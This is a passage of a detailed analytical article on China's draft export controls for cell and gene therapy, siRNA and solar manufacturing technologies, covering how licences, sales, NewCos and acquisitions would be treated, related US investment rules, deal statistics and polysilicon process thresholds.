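A **licence of a whole platform** lets the partner use the Chinese company's methods to make drugs of its own choosing. Under Wang's reading, the draft would allow this, because the partner gets only a right of use. But Kang Zisheng, an investment banker, told 第一财经 that companies will be able to license out only individual drugs, not whole platforms, and will no longer be able to sell themselves to a multinational.

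The official wording favours Wang, since the spokesperson exempted licences of the *platform* and did not limit the exemption to one drug at a time. Kang's view can be defended, because a licence for a single drug also has to include permission to use the platform for that drug, so the exemption would have a purpose even if it covered only such licences. Kang may instead be describing what he expects officials to tolerate.

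The clearest case is a **sale of platform patents**, which the draft would ban. It would also ban a sale of the platform's trade secrets.

It is less clear whether the draft would ban a **foreign purchase of a Chinese company**. Read narrowly, it would not, because the company keeps its patents and so no one has transferred the platform. Liu reads the draft as blocking foreign acquisitions, because otherwise a buyer could avoid the ban by purchasing the company instead of the patents, and Kang agrees that it blocks them. According to the brokerage research summarised in 中财网's *生物医药技术出口新规落地* (2026), the effects are also expected to fall on sales of whole platforms and on changes of actual control.

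Those readings are probably right about the ministries' aim, but the wording doesn't yet fully support them. A change of controller is one of the triggers for interim registration, while accounts of the ban mention only transfers of ownership. The ministries could resolve this by adding a phrase to the final catalogue. Until they do, a careful buyer would assume that it can't take control of a company with a listed platform. Buying a small minority stake looks safe on either reading, since control doesn't change.

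A **NewCo** is a new company abroad, usually funded by foreign investors, that receives rights to a Chinese drug and gives the Chinese developer some of its shares. Zhu Haidan of Frost & Sullivan told 第一财经 that the developer commonly licenses the overseas rights to one drug or a group of drugs for cash and shares, so it profits if the new company's value rises. She thinks there is still room for this model. A NewCo deal is an out-licence paid partly in shares, and the form of payment does not affect who owns the platform.

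If the developer instead contributes the platform itself to the NewCo as capital, the deal is one of Wang's typical ownership transfers. Even before the draft, Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, an overview by a Chinese law firm, explained that the technology export rules cover technology embedded in investments abroad, including technology that a company contributes as equity. 虎嗅网's *“Manus效应”的辐射* (2026) predicts that compliance costs will rise for NewCos whose structure involves a technology transfer. Investors would ordinarily hope to sell the NewCo to a large drug company later. If the NewCo holds only a licence, that sale should raise no new difficulty under the draft, because the platform's owner in China stays the same.

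With a **contract manufacturing order**, a foreign customer pays a Chinese company to make a drug or one of its ingredients, such as the viral vector for a CAR-T therapy. The Chinese company uses its own process and ships the result. The exemption explicitly covers such orders, which would hardly have counted as technology exports anyway, since the customer receives goods. If the contract also lets the customer take the process to another factory, the customer is getting a licence as well as a product. The draft would still allow this if the Chinese company keeps ownership.

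The reverse arrangement is common in cell therapy, where the factory often has to be near the patient. A Chinese developer that hires an American contractor to treat American patients' cells must teach the contractor its process. The exemption for services fits this case poorly, because it describes work that a Chinese company does with its own platform. The exemption for licences fits better, because the developer lets the contractor use the process for a limited purpose.

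**Joint research** matters most for technologies for finding and validating targets, which would need an export licence. If a Chinese laboratory shares such a technology with a university abroad to use the university's patient samples or equipment, the export would qualify for an automatic licence. A company selling the technology outright would have to go through the ordinary two rounds of approval. According to the brokerage research in 中财网, "entirely new" targets are ones that no one anywhere has made public. On that reading, a method that a laboratory uses only on published targets would need no licence.

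The table also shows what interim registration requires now.

| Deal | Outcome under the draft | Interim registration today |
|---|---|---|
| Out-licence of one drug | Outside the controls | Needed if the partner may use listed platform methods abroad |
| Licence of a whole platform | Outside the controls on the spokesperson's wording | Needed |
| Sale of platform patents or trade secrets | Ban | Needed |
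| Foreign purchase of a company that owns a platform | Probably a ban, but the wording is unsettled | Needed if control passes to a foreign party |
| NewCo with rights to one or several drugs | Outside the controls | Same as for an out-licence |
| NewCo that receives the platform as capital | Ban | Needed |
| Contract manufacturing in China | Outside the controls | Not needed if only the product leaves China |
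| Target-discovery technology shared in joint research abroad | Automatic licence | Needed if the partner may use the technology abroad |
| Sale of target-discovery technology | Ordinary licence, with two rounds of approval | Needed |

The first row may not apply to every licence. The draft lists platforms rather than individual drugs, so a licence that covers only the patents on one molecule, with the Chinese company supplying the finished drug, arguably involves no listed technology. Most licences also let the partner manufacture the drug. Those would include at least some platform methods, so the Chinese company should register.

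### Gracell and Argo

AstraZeneca paid about $1.2 billion for Gracell, according to 第一财经, and obtained GC012F, Gracell's leading CAR-T therapy, and its FasTCAR platform. The deal closed in early 2024, and Gracell continued as an AstraZeneca subsidiary with operations in China and the United States.

If the two companies signed the same contract after the ministries had adopted the draft, AstraZeneca would be buying shares, and the laboratories could stay in China. A lawyer for the companies could argue that the platform had neither changed owner nor left the country. An official could answer that a British company now controlled FasTCAR, and that the ministries wrote the rule to prevent that. The lawyer's argument would fit the rule's wording better, but the official's would better fit its purpose, and few buyers would risk a billion dollars on the wording alone. The deal would probably not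 go ahead in that form.

AstraZeneca would have had other options. It could have taken an exclusive licence to GC012F outside China or, on Wang's reading, a licence to use FasTCAR in its own therapies. Gracell could also have moved the platform into a separate Chinese-owned company and sold the rest of the business with a licence to the platform. Any of these would have given AstraZeneca much of the practical benefit, but AstraZeneca would have depended on a contract with an independent company that might license the same platform to a competitor or go bankrupt. Gracell's investors would also have received less money upfront.

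Novartis's agreements with Argo Biopharma, a Shanghai company that develops siRNA drugs, have the opposite structure. In January 2024 Novartis took exclusive licences to experimental Argo drugs for heart and circulatory disease, with options on others, and the companies signed another agreement in 2025, also based on licences and options. Argo did not sell itself or its platform, and it continued to develop its own drugs. If the draft were in force, the same contracts would fall outside the controls, because Novartis obtained rights to particular drugs and Argo kept the methods behind them.

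The options don't change this result. When a partner exercises an option, it gets rights to one more drug that the Chinese company has made with its platform, but the company keeps the platform. A contract that let the partner demand the platform patents after some future event would be different, because by then the company might no longer be able to transfer them legally.

The draft would allow a Chinese owner to license an entire manufacturing process abroad while keeping ownership. An older licence did this for ciltacabtagene autoleucel, a CAR-T therapy that Legend Biotech, a company with Chinese roots, developed against a cancer of the bone marrow. 第一财经 reports that Legend kept ownership of the core intellectual property and gave Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, exclusive rights to develop, produce and sell the therapy outside Greater China. Factories in the United States and Belgium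 now make it.

### When does a licence amount to a sale?

If ownership alone decides whether a deal is banned, lawyers will be tempted to write a sale as a licence that leaves the owner with only nominal title. Wang considers this the greatest compliance risk. She listed the features that would draw attention: the licence is permanent, irrevocable and absolutely exclusive, and it gives the owner no right to use or improve the technology.

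Ordinary drug licences have some of these features, so the combination matters. Nearly all are exclusive, and many let the partner keep using the know-how indefinitely after it finishes paying royalties. But they usually cover a named drug, leave the Chinese company its home market, and return the rights if the partner abandons development. On Wang's list, a licence becomes suspect when the owner has also lost its own use of the technology. A worldwide platform licence is therefore much riskier than one that excludes China, because it also covers the laboratory where the owner works.

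A company could lower the risk that its licence is treated as a disguised sale by keeping the right to use the platform for its own drugs, limiting the partner to certain diseases or targets, and ending the licence if the partner breaches it. These terms don't guarantee that the deal would be allowed, because the ministries have published no test for a disguised sale. A partner that has paid for exclusivity will also resist most of them.

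Wang expects the authorities to examine the substance of such contracts, not just their form, when companies register them in the interim period. Officials currently have no grounds to refuse a registration, so it is unclear what that scrutiny would lead to. Under the final catalogue, a disguised sale would be far more serious because the company would have exported a prohibited technology.

### Companies owned through the Cayman Islands

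Many Chinese biotech companies belong to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, often because their founders wanted to raise money from foreign funds and list in New York or Hong Kong. The holding company owns a Chinese subsidiary, which employs the scientists. Gracell had this structure, and AstraZeneca bought it through a merger with its Cayman parent.

If a Chinese subsidiary assigns its platform patents to its Cayman parent, it transfers ownership to a party abroad, even though both companies belong to the same group. The draft has no announced exception for affiliated companies, so this kind of reorganisation, which used to be routine before a stock market listing, could become illegal.

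A sale of the Cayman parent's shares is less clear. The seller and buyer are both abroad, and the Chinese subsidiary's immediate owner does not change. 虎嗅网 argues that officials will treat a technology as Chinese if the technology, team and data originated in China, wherever the company is registered. The article calls this the "Manus effect", after an AI start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. The Chinese authorities then examined the sale. The "Manus effect" is a commentator's forecast, not a rule in the draft, but the interim trigger supports this forecast because it depends on who actually controls the technology.

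That trigger applies when the controller *changes to* a foreign party, so it might not cover a company that foreigners already control. A Chinese founder who directs a company through special voting shares is plainly its controller, and a sale to AstraZeneca would shift control abroad. But if American funds already hold most of the votes, control may have been foreign for years, and the trigger might not apply to a sale to another foreign buyer. The companies with the most foreign ownership could then be the easiest for foreigners to buy, which would be odd, and the ministries may well address this in the final rules.

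The word "proprietary" in the platform entries does not make clear whether they cover a foreign-owned subsidiary's platform, because a subsidiary in Shanghai is a Chinese company even if all its shareholders are foreign. Officials who follow the approach 虎嗅网 describes would count its platform as Chinese.

### Patents filed abroad

A patent is valid only in the country that grants it, so a Chinese company that wants protection in the United States needs an American patent. Assigning that patent to a foreign buyer might not count as exporting technology from China, because the patent office has already published the invention and the right being transferred exists only in the United States.

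The interim rule seems to cover the sale anyway. In the text printed by 华尔街见闻, the registration triggers for licences and for changes of owner or controller mention technology "within China" (境内技术). The trigger for assignments mentions only transferring ownership of technology to a party abroad, with no condition on where the technology is. A Chinese company selling its American platform patents would therefore be wise to register.

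It is unclear whether the ban would apply. For AI, the spokesperson said the ministries intend to leave out technologies already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The answers on biomedicine contain no such exclusion. A published patent also differs from a published paper because readers may not use the invention without the owner's consent. A buyer of the patents gets the right to exclude others from using the invention, which is the part of ownership that matters most in the American market.

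Some companies name a foreign affiliate as the applicant from the start, so that the Chinese laboratory never owns the foreign patents. This may only make the export happen earlier, because the Regulations count the laboratory's assignment of the right to apply for a patent as an export. A new ban could hardly undo assignments made before the draft. The draft would leave little room for the practice with new inventions, at least those that are part of a platform. Even a foreign affiliate that holds every patent may lack the unpublished know-how, which remains with the engineers in China.

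### Know-how that travels with a single drug

A partner that licenses one CAR-T therapy has to learn how to make it, and so receives methods it could reuse for other therapies. Wang advises companies to draw up a separate technology list for each drug or disease, limited to the custom processes, analytical methods and quality-control procedures used only for that drug. She also recommends keeping records of every technical briefing, restricting who attends, and setting written limits on what engineers sent abroad may pass on.

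This advice seems stricter than her reading of the rule requires. If a company may license its whole platform, it may also include some platform know-how when it licenses one drug. The lists would still help it show that it has not made a disguised sale, and they protect its business by making it harder for the partner to use the know-how for other drugs. If Kang is right that only single drugs can go abroad, the lists become essential, because exporting the know-how they leave out would be banned.

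Trade secrets raise a further difficulty because, unlike patented inventions, they are protected only while others are bound to keep them confidential. If a licence lets the partner's duty of confidentiality lapse after ten years, the partner can then use or publish the method freely, and the Chinese company loses control of it in practice while still owning it on paper. Licences often contain such time limits, and the ministries have not said whether officials would treat one as a transfer.

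A chemist who has an siRNA drug can determine its sequence and see which units its designers altered, so each licensed drug reveals part of the platform's chemistry. The partner cannot learn from the molecule which of the many other variants failed. A company that wants to protect its platform would therefore guard its record of those failures more closely than the recipe for the finished drug.

### Who owns the improvements?

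Over a long licence, the partner's scientists will find better ways to run the process. Under China's Civil Code, the parties to a technology contract can agree how to share later improvements. If they don't, each side keeps what it develops, so an improvement that a licensee makes in Boston belongs to the licensee. The draft would not seem to apply to that improvement, because it was never in China.

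The opposite case, in which the contract gives the foreign partner ownership of all improvements, including those the Chinese side makes, is more dangerous for the Chinese company. Each time the engineers in Suzhou improve the platform, they create platform technology and transfer it abroad. After some years, the partner could own the version everyone uses, leaving the Chinese company with an older version that it has signed away the right to update. Wang therefore tells companies to define derived data and improvements strictly in the contract. Zhu advises them to settle whether they can keep using the same platform for other products after the cooperation ends.

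Contract research has a similar problem, because customers commonly insist on owning the results they pay for. That is fine for results about the customer's drug. But if the contractor discovers a better way of producing vectors while doing the work, that method is part of its platform, and the exemption for contract research applies only if ownership of the platform stays in China.

It is still unclear whether shared ownership would be allowed. Partners in joint research often agree to own the results together, and a foreign partner might also buy a half share in existing platform patents. The Chinese company would still be an owner, but it would have transferred part of its ownership abroad. The spokesperson's answers do not cover this case. It is harder to argue that the platform has stayed in China than it is with a licence, because a co-owner's rights continue after the cooperation ends.

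## How much cross-border drug dealmaking could the draft affect?

The draft would probably stop only one or two deals a year, because Chinese drug companies mostly grant foreign partners licences and keep ownership. It would mainly affect young platform companies whose investors hope to sell them to a foreign buyer. A rule that the US Treasury proposed six days after the Chinese draft may affect more deals, since it covers American investment in nearly every kind of Chinese drug developer.

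### Headline values and upfront payments

Chinese companies signed out-licences worth more than $130 billion in 2025, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). GaBI Online's *House Bill aims to crack down on China biotech deals* (2026) reports that two members of the US Congress put the figure at $136 billion, up from less than $5 billion in 2020. Deals in the first nine months of 2026 were worth $130 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Drug Licensing Boom Seen Intact*. At that pace, the full-year total would be about $173 billion.

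These are headline values, which add up everything the foreign partners would pay if each drug met all its development and sales targets. Most experimental drugs fail, so the Chinese companies will receive much less. The upfront payment, which the partner owes on signing, is a better measure of the money actually paid. An unsigned market brief, 中财网's *创新药出海政策边界明确* (2026), puts upfront payments in 2026 at more than $10 billion and the headline total at more than $120 billion, which makes the upfront share about 8%. The brief does not name its data source.

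A few very large contracts also distort the totals. Bristol Myers Squibb's agreement with the Chinese company Hengrui is worth up to $15.2 billion, and Pfizer's agreement with Innovent is worth up to $10.5 billion. Together they equal a fifth of the nine-month total. One contract of that size could multiply a small field's share of the total value in a single year, so the number of deals is a better guide than their value to how much dealmaking the draft could affect.

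### How many deals would the draft stop?

The data company PharmCube (医药魔方) counted 121 deals in which mainland Chinese companies transferred or licensed rights abroad between 1 January and 1 July 2026. According to 虎嗅网, about five involved a transfer of ownership and about two concerned the discovery and validation of targets. The article concludes that the draft affects about 4% of deals, which matches the share for the five ownership transfers alone (5 ÷ 121 = 4.1%). Adding the two target deals gives 5.8%, unless they are already among the five. 中财网 also reports five out of 121, but for the first seven months of the year, perhaps due to a misreading of the 1 July end date.

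The draft would probably ban fewer than 4% of the deals. The five transfers could involve any kind of drug, and neither article says how many included a cell and gene therapy or siRNA platform. For example, a company's sale of all its rights in an antibody would count towards the five, even though the draft does not cover antibodies.

The published PharmCube figures also don't show what share of all deals the two fields account for. In September 2025, Novartis signed an siRNA contract to pay Argo up to $5.2 billion, including $160 million upfront. That contract alone made up about 4% of the year's headline total, so siRNA's share was at least that large. The two fields' combined share is likely higher, since the investment banker Kang Zisheng told 第一财经 that both are popular with foreign partners.

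If cell and gene therapy and siRNA together account for 10% to 20% of all deals, and ownership transfers are as common there as elsewhere, then 0.5 to 1 of the five transfers would be in these fields, or one to two a year. On the same assumption, Chinese companies would sign 12 to 24 deals in these fields every six months. They would have to register many of these deals under the interim rule but could then complete them. The 10% to 20% share is a guess, and a proper estimate would need PharmCube's list of individual deals.

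The count may also miss some acquisitions, such as AstraZeneca's purchase of Gracell's Cayman Islands parent, because a database of transfers from China might leave out sales between parties abroad. Neither article says how many of the five transfers were acquisitions of whole companies. In its own review of cell and gene therapy deals, 第一财经 found that most were licences of a single drug, that platform licences were becoming more common, and that sales of platform ownership were extremely rare. Gracell was the only buyout it gave as an example.

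Acquisitions are larger relative to out-licences when measured by upfront cash than by headline value. The $1.2 billion price of Gracell equals 1% of the headline value of Chinese out-licences in 2026. But shareholders usually receive most of the price when a sale closes, so one purchase of that size would equal roughly a tenth of the year's upfront payments.

### What companies and investors expect

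On the day of the announcement, 财新网 reported that the industry's first concern was whether the draft covered licensing. Once it was clear that most licences could go ahead, many commentators played down the effects. On 31 October, 中财网 summarised brokerage research suggesting that serious obstacles were unlikely for mainstream drug developers and contract research companies. On 21 October, it had reported that brokers thought clearer boundaries would make foreign partners more confident, and that they expected companies such as Hengrui, Innovent and Kelun-Biotech to benefit. Kelun-Biotech is known for antibody-drug conjugates, which the draft leaves out, so its prospects are a poor guide to those of a CAR-T or siRNA company.

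虎嗅网 argues that investors would be wrong to sell shares in companies that depend on licensing. It also expects investors to start valuing platform companies as businesses that stay in China and keep producing new drugs, rather than as buyout targets. Neither 虎嗅网 nor 中财网 reports how drug companies' shares moved after the announcement, so it is unclear whether investors agreed.

Kang told 第一财经 that the draft was a response to multinationals and dollar funds buying heavily in China. He thinks it rules out buyouts of platform companies but expects little effect for some time, because recent deals in these fields were mostly for individual drugs. Zhu Haidan of Frost & Sullivan said companies would have to reconsider when to sign deals, what conditions to set for closing them and how investors would get their money back.

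The optimists are mostly talking about the industry as a whole, and the published numbers support them. The draft changes very little for a company like Hengrui, which can license out one drug after another. A small siRNA company with a promising platform but no drug in late trials is in a much worse position, because its investors may have been counting on a buyout.

### American measures that affect the same deals

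A Chinese company with an American partner or investor also has to consider three American laws or bills and one proposed regulation.

Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act in December 2025. According to GaBI Online, the law limits Chinese biotech companies' access to US government funding and their work with American drug companies that use federal money. It does not ban private licensing. The White House budget office must publish its first list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026, according to *2 Tracks, 1 Enterprise Strategy*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

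The **Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act** became law on 18 December 2025. It wrote into law an existing Treasury programme that screens American investment in Chinese technology. The act names five sectors, including semiconductors and artificial intelligence, and lets the Treasury Secretary add others (*Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026)). The Treasury must issue final regulations by 13 March 2027.

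On 22 October 2026 the US Treasury published a proposed rule that would add biotechnology to its restrictions on outbound investment. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), the rule would prohibit American investment in Chinese companies that use biological systems to produce or modify pharmaceutical compounds. These include small molecules, vaccines, antibodies, and cell and gene therapies, along with their delivery mechanisms. The rule would therefore cover far more drug companies than the Chinese draft. *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, called its prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad". The rule is not yet in force and may change, as the public can comment until 7 December.

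WilmerHale's summary of the rule does not mention siRNA. A lawyer could argue that an siRNA company does not use a biological system to produce its drugs, since manufacturers usually make siRNA by chemical synthesis, not in living cells. The argument looks weak because the Treasury's list includes small molecules, which manufacturers also mostly make by chemical synthesis, and because an siRNA company would use cells to test and improve its drugs.

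Liu (2026) reports in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* that the proposed rule spares licensing deals. Barrie (2026) writes in *US targets Chinese biotech investment, but licensing deals remain exempt* that it would affect many kinds of equity deal, including NewCos. But a representative of a multinational drug company told Yicai that the company's lawyers were still studying the rule and that its effect on equity investments and NewCos was unclear. The American venture capital firm Pivotal BioVenture Partners had not reached a conclusion either.

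The Biotech Investment National Security Act (BINSA) would go further and subject some licences to government review. Representatives John Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell introduced it in the House on 2 June 2026, and a Senate version followed on 6 August. Greenberg Traurig notes that the review could apply even when an American company takes a licence to bring a Chinese drug to the United States. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill, which will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. BioCentury's *Congressional concern growing over integration of Chinese, U.S. biopharma* (2026) suggested in June that the bill's main effect might be to put pressure on the Treasury. The Treasury did add biotechnology but did not follow the bill on licences.

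The number of licences may be one practical reason for exempting them from notification. The U.S. Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the first 21 months of its existing programme, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). PharmCube counted 121 Chinese drug deals in six months. Not all of them had American partners, but requiring notification of licences could still have greatly increased the department's workload.

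The exemption for licences may not last. The life sciences lawyer Laurie Burlingame said in Fierce Pharma's *As calls for COINS Act expansion grow* that the Treasury can restrict new types of deal without another act of Congress. In May, Moolenaar asked the Treasury to look at licences of drug patents and discovery platforms. Supporters of restrictions, such as Olivia Kosloff of the American Economic Liberties Project, argue that money spent on Chinese drugs is diverted from American start-ups. The venture capitalists Peter Kolchinsky and Tess Cameron replied that licensing gives China little leverage, because the American licensee can build its own supply chain and the government could waive Chinese patents in an emergency.

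China may also respond to the Treasury's proposal. The day after the Treasury published it, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called such restrictions discriminatory and said China would take necessary measures to protect its interests, 澎湃新闻 reported.

### Example: a NewCo that takes over an siRNA platform

Suppose a company in Shanghai has an siRNA platform and three experimental drugs. American venture funds set up a company in Boston and put $200 million into it. The Shanghai company transfers its platform patents and trade secrets to the Boston company in return for $40 million and 15% of the shares.

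In early December 2026, the parties could still do this deal if no existing control covered the platform. The Shanghai company would have to register the export with MOFCOM first. It would also have to follow China's overseas investment rules, because it would be acquiring shares in a foreign company. Greenberg Traurig reports that the State Council consolidated those rules in Decree No. 837, in force since 1 July 2026, and that they apply alongside the technology export controls.

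Once the ministries adopt the draft, the transfer would be illegal whatever the nationality of the funds, because the Boston company would own the platform.

The American proposal is harder to apply because it depends on who invests and in what. The Shanghai company's 15% stake would not make the NewCo Chinese under the Treasury's original rules, which have a 50% threshold. Burlingame told Fierce Pharma that Chinese companies usually take less than 20% of a NewCo, but she considered NewCos vulnerable because the COINS Act also covers joint ventures. If the Treasury treated the Boston company as a joint venture with a Chinese drug developer, the funds could not invest. The risk would be greater if the NewCo also bought the Shanghai laboratory, because the funds would then be paying for drug development in China.

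The parties could replace the transfer with a licence of the platform. That would probably satisfy the Chinese rule, but the American funds would still be investing in a company with a Chinese shareholder. Limiting the licence to one drug would reduce the risk under the Chinese rule but would not solve the American problem. The Shanghai company could avoid both problems by licensing one drug to an established American drug company for cash and royalties, because it would keep its platform and the American company would not be buying shares.

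| Deal | China's draft | US Treasury proposal |
|---|---|---|
| NewCo receives the platform in exchange for shares | Ban | Ban if the NewCo counts as a joint venture |
| NewCo licenses the platform for cash and shares | Outside the controls on the spokesperson's wording | Same risk |
| NewCo licenses one drug for cash and shares | Outside the controls | Same risk |
| American drug company licenses one drug for cash and royalties | Outside the controls | Spared |

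Burlingame thought that the American law would probably not cover a pure licence, but that it might cover a contract with an equity component or an option. An American drug company that wants to buy shares in its Chinese partner when it takes a licence would therefore need separate advice on the share purchase.

European investors would have more freedom, because the Treasury's rule applies to Americans and the foreign companies they control. He Xiang, chief financial officer of the Chinese drugmaker 3SBio, told Yicai that European drug companies face less pressure from the proposal. A NewCo funded only by Europeans could therefore license an siRNA drug for cash and shares with little concern about the American rule. But it could not acquire the platform, because China's ban would apply to European buyers too.

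### Founders and investors who lose a foreign buyer

If a foreign company buys a Chinese biotech firm for $1.2 billion, most of the money goes to the founders and other shareholders. If the firm instead signs a licence with a headline value of $1.2 billion, the firm itself receives about $100 million on signing, assuming the average upfront share for 2026 of 8%. It will usually spend that money on research and trials, so shareholders who want to cash out still have to find a buyer for their shares.

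This is a particular problem for venture capital funds, which commonly have to return money to their own investors after about ten years. They could still sell the firm to a Chinese drug company or list it on a stock exchange. But a Chinese buyer has less reason to offer a high price if it knows that foreign companies can't bid, and a listing depends on market conditions.

One argument for keeping a platform is that the firm can earn money from it repeatedly. Zhu told 第一财经 that keeping the platform lets the value of earlier investment support further research in China, and 虎嗅网 compares the income to compound interest. Demand for licences also seems likely to last. Luo Fei of the venture capital firm Green Pine Capital Partners told Yicai that foreign drugmakers need new products to replace revenue from drugs whose patents are expiring.

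Licence income could make up for lost buyers at firms with several good drugs in trials. It is less likely to help a firm whose platform works well in the laboratory but has not produced a drug with convincing results in patients. Zhu advises companies that want to license out drugs to concentrate on clinical evidence and manufacturing quality, which take years and a lot of money. A buyer of the whole company might have paid for the platform before that evidence existed.

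The American proposal could make it harder to raise the money for those years. If the Treasury adopts it, American venture funds could no longer invest in most Chinese drug developers, and the Chinese draft would reduce other foreign funds' chances of a profitable sale. Trency Gu, a managing director at the investment firm HongShan, told Yicai that companies can find workable solutions if regulators provide clear and detailed rules. If regulators don't, funding for new Chinese cell therapy and siRNA companies would probably fall first, followed years later by the number of drugs available to license.

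## Which solar manufacturing technologies would be controlled?

The October draft lists twelve solar technologies and would ban the export of five and restrict the export of the other seven. They cover producing very pure silicon (polysilicon), slicing it into wafers, and turning the wafers into cells that generate electricity. The draft covers the last stage of manufacturing, wiring cells together into panels (modules), only for panels made with perovskites, a newer material.

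The table follows the list in the brokerage CITIC Securities' *限制出口与新行业规范同步征求意见* (2026), which gives figures for five entries and only names the other seven. The figures for heterojunction cells come from *中国拟对12项光伏技术出口管制* (2026), an article from The Paper reprinted by the finance portal 东方财富网.

| Stage | Technology | Class | Known threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | Cold hydrogenation in a fluidised bed | Prohibited | At least 250,000 tonnes of trichlorosilane a year per line |
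| Polysilicon | Silane fluidised-bed process | Prohibited | At least 20,000 tonnes a year per line |
| Polysilicon | Engineering of polysilicon plants | Restricted | At least 30,000 tonnes a year per line |
| Polysilicon | Reduction process (the furnace step of the Siemens process) | Restricted | At least 800 tonnes a year per furnace |
| Wafer | Pulling single-crystal silicon rods | Restricted | No figure in CITIC's list |
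| Wafer | Machining the rods | Restricted | No figure in CITIC's list |
| Wafer | Making ultra-thin, large wafers | Restricted | No figure in CITIC's list |
| Wafer | Making very thin wafers | Prohibited | 70 micrometres or less |
| Cell | High-efficiency TOPCon and back-contact cells | Restricted | No figure in CITIC's list |
| Cell | Heterojunction cells | Restricted | For p-type cells, at least 23% efficiency on the ground or 20.5% in space |
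| Cell | Edge passivation | Prohibited | No figure in CITIC's list |
| Cell and module | Perovskite and tandem cells and modules | Prohibited | No figure in CITIC's list |

An entry with a blank may still cover only some versions of a technology, so an exporter would have to check the annex itself. CITIC leaves out the heterojunction figures too, and MOFCOM's spokesperson said in answers printed by 华尔街见闻 that most of the 40 technologies have specific technical indicators. *China proposes ban on exports of perovskite, tandem solar manufacturing technology* (Shaw, 2026) describes the perovskite ban as covering "selected high-efficiency" technologies, which suggests a threshold there as well.

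The division into banned and restricted technologies is better supported. 中财网 also lists thin wafers, edge passivation and perovskite tandems as banned, and TOPCon and heterojunction as restricted. It adds one more restricted technique, coating copper with silver to make cell contacts. This is probably a control point within one of the cell entries, since it is not on CITIC's list of twelve.

In 2025 China had 95.3% of the world's capacity for polysilicon, 96.4% for wafers, 90.3% for cells and 76.2% for modules, according to the China Photovoltaic Industry Association's *光伏技术出口管控并非设置“拦路虎”* (2026). The draft does not cover ordinary module assembly, where China's lead is smallest and many other countries already have factories. The percentages count all factories at each stage, so they are weak evidence of who has the listed processes.

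### Polysilicon

The silicon that smelters make from quartz is about 99% pure. Solar cells need much purer silicon because metal impurities trap the electrons that light frees. To purify it, manufacturers convert the silicon into a compound with a low boiling point, usually trichlorosilane, distil that compound, and then convert it back into silicon.

Most polysilicon producers turn the purified gas into solid silicon with the Siemens process, which the German company developed in the 1950s. Inside a closed furnace, an electric current heats thin silicon rods to roughly 1,100 °C. Trichlorosilane and hydrogen flow past, and silicon from the gas settles on the rods. After several days, when the rods are thick enough, workers switch off the furnace, take them out and break them into chunks. The furnace wall has to stay cool so that silicon doesn't settle there too, which means the cooling water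 absorbs a lot of heat from the rods.

The fluidised-bed process blows silane, a gas made of silicon and hydrogen, upwards through small silicon grains, which float and churn like a boiling liquid. Silane breaks down at a much lower temperature than trichlorosilane, and its silicon settles on the grains. As the grains grow heavier, they sink to the bottom, where operators remove them without stopping the reactor. The finished granules don't need crushing before they go into a crucible. Silicon dust, hydrogen trapped in the granules and impurities rubbed off the reactor wall kept the process marginal for many years.

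Making polysilicon in a silane fluidised bed uses much less electricity than the Siemens process. On the day the ministries published the export draft, China's industry ministry proposed new standards for solar factories. According to CITIC Securities, new plants that use trichlorosilane would have to stay below 37 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of polysilicon, and new silane fluidised-bed plants below 15. At those limits, a fluidised-bed line that makes 20,000 tonnes a year would use 440 million kilowatt-hours a year less than a Siemens line that makes the same amount from trichlorosilane.

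Even so, most of China's capacity uses the Siemens process. Lü Jinbiao, an energy specialist at a Tsinghua University institute in Suzhou, told The Paper that China can make 3.5 million tonnes of advanced polysilicon a year, 3 million with the Siemens process and 500,000 with the silane fluidised bed (东方财富网). The fluidised bed's share is therefore about 14%. It is a mature industrial process, and the ban would apply to plants already in full production.

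Lü's description of the silane process as entirely developed by Chinese companies is slightly overstated. GCL, the main Chinese producer, agreed in 2016 to buy fluidised-bed technology from the bankrupt American company SunEdison, though GCL made it work on a larger scale than any American company had.

The other banned polysilicon process has an obscure name and may matter more. Both routes leave behind large amounts of silicon tetrachloride, a corrosive liquid that a plant can't simply throw away. In cold hydrogenation, the plant reacts it with hydrogen and fresh silicon in a fluidised bed to make new trichlorosilane:

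3 SiCl₄ + 2 H₂ + Si → 4 SiHCl₃

"Cold" means around 500 °C, compared with more than 1,000 °C for the older method. A silane plant depends on this step completely, because making one molecule of silane takes four molecules of trichlorosilane and leaves three of silicon tetrachloride:

4 SiHCl₃ → SiH₄ + 3 SiCl₄

By weight, that is about 19.3 tonnes of trichlorosilane per tonne of silicon. A fluidised-bed line at the 20,000-tonne threshold needs about 386,000 tonnes of trichlorosilane a year, or the output of roughly one and a half hydrogenation units of the size the draft would ban. A Siemens line also produces silicon tetrachloride and needs the same kind of unit, but with somewhat less capacity per tonne of silicon.

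### Checking a Siemens plant against the thresholds

According to Lü, China's best Siemens plants now have lines of about 30,000 tonnes a year, furnaces of 800 tonnes and hydrogenation units of more than 250,000 tonnes. Suppose a Chinese engineering company wants to supply such a line to a customer abroad.

The line makes 30,000 tonnes, which just meets the threshold for plant engineering, so the company needs a licence. Each of its 38 furnaces (30,000 ÷ 800 = 37.5) just meets the threshold for the reduction process, so that needs a licence too. The line also needs two or three 250,000-tonne hydrogenation units to recycle its waste. The draft prohibits units of that size, so the company could get licences for the rest of the plant but not for these units.

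If the engineers made everything slightly smaller, they could design a 29,000-tonne line with 42 furnaces of 700 tonnes each and three hydrogenation units of 190,000 tonnes each. None of the four polysilicon entries in CITIC's list would cover any of it. The customer would pay more per tonne of capacity, because large units are cheaper to build and run, but would get a plant that would have been among the most modern in the world not long ago. CITIC mentions no rule against splitting a large plant into smaller units, and the ministries may want one.

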